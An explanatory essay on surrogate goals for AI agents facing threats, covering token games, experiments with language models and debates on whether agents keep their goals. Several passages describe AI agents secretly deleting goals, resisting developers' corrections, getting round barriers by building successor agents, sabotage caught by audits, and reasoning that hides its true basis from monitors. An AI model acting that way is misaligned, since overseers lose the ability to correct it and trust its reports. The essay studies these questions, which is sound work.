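Each country could also claim the full seaway, including the part in the other's territory. If only one does this, international outrage leaves it with a payoff of −10 and gives the other 10, so neither would do it by default. But if both claim the full seaway and only one sends its navy, the one that does gets 8 and the other gets −1. Their total of 7 is higher than the 5 they get when one country wins just the disputed part, because controlling more of the seaway brings increasing returns.

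Suppose both countries expect to win the disputed part, which is worth 5. No agreement on a single outcome can satisfy them, because the most that both can get at once is 3.5. They can still agree to play what Sauerberg and Oesterheld call a token game. Each country secretly writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and they turn the papers over together. A public random draw then decides what they have to do. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

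| What they write | Payoffs if they had done it | Payoffs in the token game | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "announcement" | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | Share control (20%), or let A (40%) or B (40%) take the full seaway |
| A "navy", B "announcement" | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | Let A (2/3) or B (1/3) take the full seaway |
| A "announcement", B "navy" | 0, 5 | 2, 5 | Let B (2/3) or A (1/3) take the full seaway |
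| Both "navy" | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | Share control (50%) or go to war (50%) |

Every payoff v from the original dispute becomes 0.6v + 2 in the token game. Neither country does worse in any row, and the trade-offs between the two options stay the same, so in both games a country does better with "navy" as long as the chance that its rival chooses "navy" is below 3/13, or about 23%. If each country chooses "navy" with that probability, the token game lowers the risk of war from 5.3% to 2.7% and raises the average payoff from 1.54 to 2.92.

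The agreement keeps some risk of war because, without that risk, the token game would no longer resemble the dispute it replaces. If a clash on paper always led to shared control, a country that wrote "navy" would get at least as much as one that wrote "announcement", whatever its rival wrote, so both countries would have good reason to write "navy".

The countries also have to carry out the result, and they will often regret it. A country that has to let its rival take the full seaway gets −1, but it could get 10 by claiming only the disputed part and leaving its rival to face the outrage. The penalty for breaking the agreement must therefore exceed 11. A treaty or the countries' reputations could in principle provide that penalty, because navies and announcements are easy to see.

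This arrangement doesn't require anyone to inspect preferences or appoint a representative. The countries can play the token game themselves and for real stakes, so a country that becomes more aggressive still risks a war. But the arrangement depends on people playing equivalent games in equivalent ways. A leader might write "navy" on a piece of paper more readily than order ships to sea, even if the payoffs justify the same choice in both cases.

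The two games are also equivalent only if the countries know each other's payoffs. Suppose A would really lose 20 from war instead of 10. By default, A would send its navy only if the chance of B doing the same was below 13.0%, but in the token game the threshold is 14.1%, so the mistake makes A slightly bolder.

A bigger limitation for surrogate goals is that both sides have to agree to the token game. Bob would have to agree before he threatens Alice. There must also be some extra value to distribute. If neither country could claim the full seaway, no token game could help, because there would be no extra value to improve the outcomes in which one side wins outright.

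Sauerberg and Oesterheld show how much more would be possible if all players could credibly reveal what they would have done by default. An improvement would then exist whenever the game still had a wasteful outcome after removing the options that no sensible player would choose. The two countries could share control whenever both would otherwise have sent their navies. But this again requires proving a counterfactual. Each country would have to prove that it would have sent its navy without the agreement, and that it didn't just say so because it expected the agreement to prevent a war.

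In a paper from November 2026, Sauerberg and Oesterheld extend token games by letting players destroy some of their own payoffs, pay each other, or trade with outsiders. Payments alone can create an improvement even in games where every option is a sensible choice. The earlier token games could do this only if a single agreed outcome was better for everyone. When trading with outsiders, the players sell a security that pays out if the token game ends badly. In a version of Chicken, it pays 24 if both players dare. If each dares one time in six, the security is worth 24/36, or about 0.67, and the players keep the sale price whatever happens. They also tested several methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Token games with payments or destroyed payoffs worked substantially better than earlier methods, and payments helped most.

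### Experiments on equal treatment

A threatener with access to a language model can test directly whether the model treats surrogate and default threats alike. In April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues published what they believe to be the first experiments on surrogate goals. They used versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from November 2023 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from March 2024, which are all far less capable than current models.

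The team used GPT-4 to draft 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. Each scenario has a default threat, a surrogate threat to burn the same amount of money, and a pointless threat, such as one to spend the money on baking pineapple pizzas. In early trials, some models never gave in, so they would trivially have treated default and surrogate threats equally. Others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. The team therefore wrote a long prompt telling the models to give in to highly effective threats and ignore ineffective ones. The concession rates in the experiments depend partly on this prompt.

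They compared four ways to make a model respond to burning threats as it had responded to default threats:

- a single prompt that explains surrogate goals and asks the model to adopt one
- fine-tuning, which was possible only with GPT-3.5
- the three-step method (detection, translation and response in separate prompts)
- the three-step method with a model fine-tuned to do the translation

To measure the mismatch, they sampled 20 replies to each threat and compared how often the model gave in. Sampling noise makes this harder than it sounds. Even if a model gives in to both kinds of threat exactly 40% of the time, the squared difference between two samples of 20 averages 0.024, which looks like a gap of about 15 percentage points. The team corrected for this by subtracting the expected noise:

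(x̄ − ȳ)² − sₓ²/n − sᵧ²/n

Here x̄ and ȳ are the shares of replies that give in to each threat, sₓ² and sᵧ² are the sample variances, and n is 20. The researchers then averaged the result over all scenarios. The corrected figure is right on average, but it can be negative when the two samples happen to be very similar.

Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, followed closely by the three-step method, and the single prompt did much worse. The ranking was the same for every model, although the three-step method gave usable results in only 55 scenarios with GPT-3.5 because the model refused to translate many of the threats. The single prompt also changed the responses to default threats, which the other two methods left almost unchanged.

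Oesterheld and colleagues note that a true mean squared difference of 0.001 corresponds to an average gap of about 3 percentage points. A gap of that size could matter to a threatener. If the owner's agent gave in to 37% of burning threats instead of 40%, the competitor would go back to advertisements unless the owner raised the cost ratio from 1.25 to just over 1.4. An average over many scenarios is also weak evidence of the gap in the one scenario that a particular threatener cares about.

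### Side effects, and why separate prompts help

A model with a surrogate goal shouldn't start protecting banknotes when nobody is making a threat. To test this, the team wrote 1,216 threat-free scenarios in which the model could prevent money from burning. The three-step method changed the probability that a model would do so by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. The single prompt changed it by a bit over 5 points if the model could reason in writing first, and by more than 10 points if it couldn't, which the team considers unacceptable in most circumstances. Fine-tuning matched responses to threats most closely, but it changed the probability by about 9 points, more than the three-step method did.

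The single prompt also made Claude 3 Opus score much lower on tests of general ability, apparently because the model refused more questions. GPT-4's scores stayed about the same, but it became much more likely to refuse when asked whether it agreed with statements about values and personality. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on the ability scores.

The prompts used in the experiments offer a clear reason why a model might refuse a threat more often when its input shows that the threat is harmless. The general prompt tells the model to ignore any threat that doesn't harm the user. One of its examples is a promise to waste one's own resources on useless actions, which describes burning money almost exactly. A model that is also instructed to take burning threats seriously therefore has conflicting instructions, and may resolve the conflict by refusing. In the three-step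 method, the model that makes the decision receives only a threat to run advertisements, so there is no conflict. The team did not measure how much of the single prompt's poor performance came from this conflict.

The three-step method is also easier to verify, because an outsider could read its prompts and the short program that connects them, and confirm that the deciding model never sees the original threat. With fine-tuning, the same behaviour is hidden in the weights. The fine-tuned model's written reasoning may not reveal it either, because in two of the three main versions the team trained the model to answer burning threats with reasoning written for default threats. However, a model in the three-step method has no real goal of preventing money from being burned, so it can't serve as the AI in the delegation proposal, which requires one.

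### What can be known about a trained model's goals

Ideally, a competitor would check that a trained model has a goal by finding the goal inside it. A model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that people can't easily decode activations, and presents a method for translating them into text. A translation that mentioned dread of burning money would be some evidence of a surrogate goal, but the competitor would also need to know that the translation was accurate and that the dread would affect the model's decisions.

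Researchers have become less ambitious about explaining models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al.) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved during 2025 from reverse-engineering networks to more practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic. The team there used to aim mainly for a full understanding of the mechanisms inside neural networks, and now concentrates on work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Tools that turn activations into text already support some of Anthropic's monitoring, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A threatener deciding whether to trust a stranger's AI would have even less evidence, since it would normally lack the access that Anthropic has to its own models.

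Reading a model's written reasoning is easier, but that reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent could therefore refuse a surrogate threat because the threat is harmless, without ever writing that reason down.

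Training a goal into a model is also unreliable. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model trained on a hundred short stories about extortion to treat burned money as a loss might not treat it that way in a six-month negotiation between governments, and tests on similar stories wouldn't reveal this.

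Behavioural audits can find some hidden aims. Researchers at Anthropic trained models to sabotage the company overtly, and found that audits before deployment could catch such a model. An override of a surrogate goal would be much harder to find, because the agent would have to behave differently from an honest one only when someone really threatened to burn money.

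## Whether an agent would keep its surrogate goal

A surrogate goal protects the original goal only while the agent keeps it. An agent that can add a goal can usually remove one too. Once the agent has adopted the surrogate goal, it uses its new goals to judge whether removing it is a good idea.

### Why agents usually protect their goals

Omohundro (2009) argued in *AGI-08 Talk* that almost any sufficiently powerful AI will want to keep its goals, because it will judge any change to them by the goals it has now. An AI that loves books, for example, would guard against becoming one that loves burning them, because that future self would destroy what it values.

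Omohundro allowed for three unusual cases in which an agent might change its goals. The agent's goal might refer to its own stored goals. Its goals might take up so much memory that it would benefit from deleting the parts it never expects to use. Or it might gain by showing others that its goals have changed, a case Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman. For example, an agent that comes to value revenge for its own sake, and makes this known, may deter attackers. A surrogate goal also works through other agents' reactions, but it redirects threats instead of deterring them.

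*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) examines this last case in detail. A rational agent should change its goals only if it expects the change to serve its old goals better. This normally requires that other agents' behaviour matters to it and that they can at least partly observe its goals. Keeping its old goals and merely acting as if it had new ones would not always work as well. In the paper's counterexample, a villain with a brain scanner will shoot anyone whose goals haven't really changed.

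In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument for goal preservation as a theorem. At each step in their model, the agent chooses an action and the utility function it will have at the next step. Whether it keeps its current utility function depends on how it evaluates the future.

- A hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the goals it will have at that moment. It therefore gives itself a utility function that returns the highest possible score whatever happens.
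- An ignorant agent uses its current goals but doesn't realise that changing them will change its later decisions. It is indifferent to such changes and may make a disastrous one by accident.
- A realistic agent uses its current goals and correctly predicts how its changed self would act.

The realistic agent values an action at

E[u + γF(π′)]

where u is its current utility function, γ is the weight it gives to the future, and π′ is the policy that its next self would follow. F is the value of following that policy, still measured by u. Everitt and colleagues proved that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, it will only ever make changes that leave its behaviour optimal by its initial goals.

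Alice would realistically keep her dread of spheres, because by her current goals a sphere would still be terrible even if her later self didn't mind it. If she were hedonistic, she might delete the dread just to be rid of it.

However, the proof assumes that what the agent observes can't depend on how it has changed its own goals. Everitt and colleagues describe this as mainly a technical assumption, which is reasonable if nothing outside the agent reacts to its internals. Threats violate the assumption, because Bob decides what to threaten based on what he thinks Alice values. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that a realistic agent would adopt a surrogate goal, or guarantee that it would keep one.

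### Yudkowsky's objection

In the Arbital article, Yudkowsky argues that a utility function with a surrogate goal is not reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent with it would, on reflection, prefer a different one. The designers add the surrogate because they expect threateners to threaten whatever the AI most wants to avoid. The AI can follow the same reasoning and will realise that the threatened event would happen only because its own utility function singles it out, so it will want to leave the surrogate out of any successor it builds.

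The business example shows how strong this motive would be. The table lists the average loss per threat for four things the owner's agent might do next, with the same costs and 40% concession rate as before. It assumes that the number of threats stays the same.

| What the agent does next | What threateners target | Loss by the agent's new goals | Loss by the owner's goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the surrogate goal | The surrogate | $1,480 | $280 |
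| Deletes it openly | The original goal | $1,480 | $1,480 |
| Deletes it secretly | The surrogate, until they notice | $2,000 | $0 |
| Adds a second surrogate | The second surrogate | $280 | $280 |

Judged by its new goals, the agent gains $1,200 per threat by adding a second surrogate, the same amount the owner gained from the first. The first surrogate removed the average harm from executed threats, (1 − p)h, from the owner's loss. For an agent with the goals U + V, a further surrogate W removes the same term again. Baumann accepts this part of the objection, agreeing that an agent which has come to dread platinum spheres may want to protect that surrogate goal with another. It would then have the same reason to protect the new one, and so on.

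The case for deletion is weaker. An agent that openly stops minding burned money will face threats to run advertisements instead, which it minds just as much. If it deletes the goal secretly, threateners will keep threatening to burn money and its later self will always refuse to give in, so more money will be burned. By the goals the agent has before the deletion, that is worse than keeping the surrogate.

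But the agent is only indifferent to open deletion, so a small change in the assumptions can give it a motive to delete the surrogate. If the surrogate attracts 10% more threats than the original goal did, deleting it would save the agent $148 by its new goals for each threat it then faced, even though the owner's loss would rise from $308 to $1,480. The agent would also have a motive if it minded the surrogate outcome more than the original harm. Yudkowsky's version is an extreme case of this, in which the AI considers the surrogate outcome the worst possible event and so would rather face any threat against human values. His objection is therefore strongest when the agent minds the surrogate outcome far more than the original harm, and much weaker when the two are about equally bad and the surrogate is no more tempting to threaten.

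Yudkowsky also suggests a possible fix, in which the surrogate could be a kind of event that nobody otherwise cares about but that would probably happen at least once even without threats. The AI would then have a reason to keep the goal, because a successor without it would do nothing to prevent such events. Suppose accidental money fires would cost the agent $200 a year, as measured by its new goals, and it can prevent them for $20. If it faces about one threat a year, it saves $180 by keeping the goal, which is more than the $148 it would save by deleting the goal.

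The owner has to pay $20 a year to prevent fires that don't matter to them, so the repair gives up some non-interference. Yudkowsky notes that the weight on the surrogate would have to be low enough for the AI to spend only a little effort on it. The repair also addresses only deletion of the surrogate goal, so an agent that prevents accidental fires can still add a second surrogate to protect the first.

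### What happens to the original goal

A chain of surrogates need not harm the owner. If threateners move from burning money to shredding it, and then to something else equally harmless, the owner still loses $280 per threat. The effect on the owner depends on whether every step in the chain deflects threats and what happens when one step fails.

If the agent keeps its earlier surrogates, a threatener who doubts the newest one can still threaten an older one. If each of two surrogates has an independent 10% chance of failing to convince a threatener, both fail only 1% of the time. If the agent instead drops the first surrogate when it adopts the second, its original goal is exposed 10% of the time. In practice, the doubts probably won't be independent. Someone who thinks the agent is lying about one strange goal will likely doubt the other too, and may stop keeping track if the agent announces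 a new goal every month.

Long chains can also make it too cheap to carry out threats. With a cost ratio of 1.25 at each step, the agent takes the shredding of $64 as seriously as the burning of $80. After ten surrogates, carrying out a threat costs only about $11, and threats are profitable up to a refusal rate of about 98% instead of 83%. With a ratio of 1.01, ten surrogates reduce the cost only to about $90.50. This is another reason to prefer the smallest discount that works.

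The agent may also keep its surrogate goal and spend too much on protecting it. An agent that fears water guns as much as real ones could campaign for a ban on water guns. It would see no gain in a complete ban under its new goals if it understood that this would bring back real guns, because it minds both equally. But it could still want to prevent water-gun injuries that have nothing to do with threats. If it considers a soaking as bad as losing $2,000 and has a 1% chance each year of being squirted by accident, it would pay up to $20 a year to remove that risk. If it considers a soaking a thousand times worse, it would pay up to $20,000 a year.

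This problem is worst when the original goal favours the surrogate outcome. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and expects to meet hostile agents. It gives itself an intense dislike of green paperclips, so that enemies who want to hurt it will make them and serve its original goal. Baumann proposes a similar surrogate goal of preventing an outcome that is close to ideal by the original goal, so that executed threats would have very good results. But when nobody is making threats, the paperclip AI would avoid making green paperclips and might destroy any it found. Baumann considers this variant especially brittle and suggests that a dormant surrogate might solve the interference problem.

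### Making further changes unattractive

Baumann thinks Yudkowsky's objection could be overcome. Alice could commit to not changing her utility function again, for instance by caring intrinsically about keeping the new one. If Bob then threatened to make a sphere, she would still respond as someone who dreads spheres, because giving up her aversion to them would seem even worse to her.

An aversion to changing its goals will keep an agent from adopting a second surrogate goal only if the agent minds the change more than it would gain from it. If the owner's agent expects ten threats, a second surrogate is worth $12,000 by its new goals, so the agent must mind changing its goals more than losing $12,000. But this aversion gives threateners something else to threaten. Someone who gained access to the agent's code could threaten to rewrite its goals unless it conceded, and if they carried out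 that threat, the agent might no longer care about the owner's business at all.

An aversion to change might also be too narrow. Omohundro imagines an AI made to feel nauseous at the thought of altering its own code. A capable AI might then build other agents to do what it can't bring itself to do, or add a new layer of software on top of its old code. Similarly, the owner's agent could keep its dread of burning money but hand its bargaining over to a new agent with an additional surrogate goal.

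A rule for keeping surrogate goals has to cover any new agents that an agent creates. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), a paper about goals that let people update them, similarly defines a goal as recursively corrigible if it is corrigible and any new agents it gives an agent a reason to create also have recursively corrigible goals.

The paper also contains a useful test for whether a goal encourages an agent to tamper with it. The test caps the value the agent places on the results of changing its goal at what it could get by keeping the goal. If this cap would change which actions are best, the goal encourages tampering. The owner's agent fails the test because it adds a second surrogate to reduce its loss from $1,480 to $280. With the cap, it would have to count adding the second surrogate as a loss of $1,480 too, so even a tiny cost of making the change would stop it. An agent that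 always applied this cap would have no reason to extend the chain, even if it had no aversion to change itself. But the cap would also have stopped it from adopting the first surrogate, so its designers would have to install that surrogate before the cap or at the same time.

Another approach is to let the old goals veto later changes. Miller and colleagues describe an AI that wants paperclips and forms an alliance with one that wants thumbtacks. To build trust, each changes its goals to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally. A third AI then threatens war unless they adopt its goals of making thumbtacks and ridding the universe of paperclips. They agree, because by their shared goals the extra thumbtacks are worth more than the lost paperclips. The first AI made both changes voluntarily, and each was reasonable by the goals it had at the time, yet it ended up wanting to eliminate paperclips.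 It could have prevented this by adding a rule to the first change that allowed further changes only if they were also good by its original goal.

A version of this rule suits surrogate goals quite well. Suppose the agent may change its goals only if the change is better by the owner's goals or its own new goals, and worse by neither. In the table, this rules out deleting the surrogate openly, which hurts the owner, and deleting it secretly, which is worse by the agent's new goals. It allows a second surrogate, which leaves the owner no worse off. If the rule considered only the owner's goals, the agent could delete the surrogate whenever it was confident that threateners wouldn't notice. Miller and colleagues point out that other agents may trust a change less if the old goals make it easier to reverse. A threatener should find a rule that considers both sets of goals more reassuring, because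 it protects the surrogate as well as the original goal.

The bluntest solution is to make it impossible for the agent to change its goals, so that it has to respond to Bob's threat with the goals it already has. Baumann credits Johannes Treutlein with the worry that there may be other, undiscovered good reasons to change a utility function. The agent would also be stuck with its surrogate if changing circumstances made it unsuitable. Everitt and colleagues make a related point about punishing every self-modification. Some modifications are useful, such as those that speed up the agent's calculations without really changing its behaviour, and it may be hard to write a rule that allows only these. Omohundro doubts that barriers would work, since an intelligent system that would gain by changing itself will treat them as problems to solve.

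### Surrogates that exist only when someone makes a threat

An agent that has its surrogate goal only during a threat has less time to want to change it. The dormant surrogate that Baumann suggests could be either a permanent dislike of spheres that people make to carry out threats, or a trigger that changes Alice's goals only when someone threatens her. With the permanent dislike, she already fears threats to make spheres, so she has the usual reason to add another surrogate. With the trigger, her goals between threats are just U, and having the trigger is good according to U.

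Baumann says that Alice seems to have no incentive to remove the trigger while she still follows her initial goals. This is true if threateners would notice its absence and go back to threatening her original goal. In the business example, secretly removing it would reduce the owner's loss from $280 to nothing while threateners believed it was still there. If they find out in time with probability q, the average loss is $1,480q, so secret removal reduces the average loss if q is below about 19%.

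Suppose Bob has bound himself to make the sphere unless Alice pays, and this has activated V. A second surrogate would come too late to redirect his threat. Deleting V wouldn't stop him either, and it would make Alice less likely to pay later. So if Bob's threat is already binding when it activates V, Alice has no reason to change her goals while V is active. If he could still switch to a different threat, she might try to offer him another surrogate.

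The new goal also has to switch off afterwards, or Alice will have a permanent surrogate goal with all the usual problems. But she may not want it to switch off. Miller and colleagues predict that an AI with new goals would guard against any hidden mechanism that could restore its old ones. While Alice dreads the sphere, she may worry that her later self will remove the trigger and ignore the next threat. The designers would therefore have to put the switch beyond her control.

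A representative for a single dispute offers a similar advantage. An AI that handles one negotiation and then shuts down has little time to choose a new surrogate, announce it and convince the other side. When a threat arrives, it still wants to avoid the surrogate outcome and has no authority to change that goal. A human lawyer whose fee depends on avoiding a harmless clash can't easily rewrite the contract, but might be able to insure the fee. If a clash reduced the fee by $10,000 and the insurer paid the lawyer $10,000, the lawyer would no longer have a financial reason to avoid it. The contract would have to forbid both such insurance and secret payments from the client.

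### Following a policy without changing goals

The regress starts because the agent comes to care about the surrogate. An agent that uses updateless decision theory may not need to care about it. Such an agent works out which policy, covering every situation it might face, is best by its goals, and then follows that policy instead of choosing the best action at each moment. Baumann points out that if the best policy for U is to respond to some threats as if the agent had the goals U + V, the agent will do so.

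Suppose Bob threatens to make a sphere and Alice still cares only about U. If she considers only what to do now, she will refuse, because the sphere is harmless. If she is updateless, she will compare policies. In the business example, if the agent ignores all threats to burn money, threateners who expect this will threaten advertisements instead, at an average cost of $1,480. If the agent treats burning threats like advertisement threats, the cost is $280. An updateless agent therefore concedes to 40% of burning threats, even though it knows that the fire wouldn't hurt the owner, because receiving a threat doesn't change its reason for choosing the policy.

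Such an agent has no dread to delete or protect with another surrogate, no reason to prevent accidental fires, and no wish to hide what it minds. But it needs threateners to predict its policy. If the chance that they would notice a policy of ignoring burning threats were below about 19%, that policy would be better for U. The agent also follows whichever policy it thinks is best, so it might switch to refusing every threat if it concluded that was better still.

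An agent that doesn't already follow updateless decision theory would have to adopt it, and something would then have to keep the agent from abandoning it. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore treats the decision to follow the theory as a commitment in itself.

The three-prompt agents that Oesterheld and colleagues built have no surrogate goal to delete or protect. The program that translates threats keeps such an agent to its policy only as long as the owner leaves the program in place.

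### When rules against change come too early

A rule that stops an AI from dropping a surrogate goal can also stop it from adopting one. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, an AI needs approval to change its values but outlives everyone who could give that approval, so it can't adopt a surrogate goal. Its developers weren't thinking about surrogate goals when they made the rule.

The Center thinks its suggested exception for surrogate goals would add very little risk of misalignment. That depends on how the exception is written, because a misaligned AI could call almost any change a surrogate goal. Even if the AI could only add goals, a new one with enough weight would override everything else, as Yudkowsky's surrogate goal would if the AI spent all its effort on preventing the event. The exception would therefore need to limit the new goal's weight and require its target to be harmless.

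Another option is a corrigible AI, which lets its developers change its goals. Everitt and colleagues note that realistic agents would otherwise resist such corrections, so an AI might resist its developers' attempts to remove a badly chosen surrogate. With a corrigible AI, the developers could install a surrogate, replace it when circumstances change and stop the AI from adding more. Threateners would then have to trust the developers, who don't mind the surrogate outcome and would be better off removing the goal if nobody noticed. If a war killed the developers, the AI would need an exception to adopt a surrogate on its own.

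The Center thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but it doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely, because AIs or people might rule them out by mistake. It plans to collect examples of how this could happen and, ideally, turn them into a checklist for developers and AIs. It also plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, including when a user asks for one, and whether they fail to look for alternatives before a high-stakes decision. The Center worries that training models to avoid these mistakes could backfire by making them too slow to commit. A surrogate goal has to be in place before the threat, so an AI that waits too long to commit may lose the chance to adopt one.
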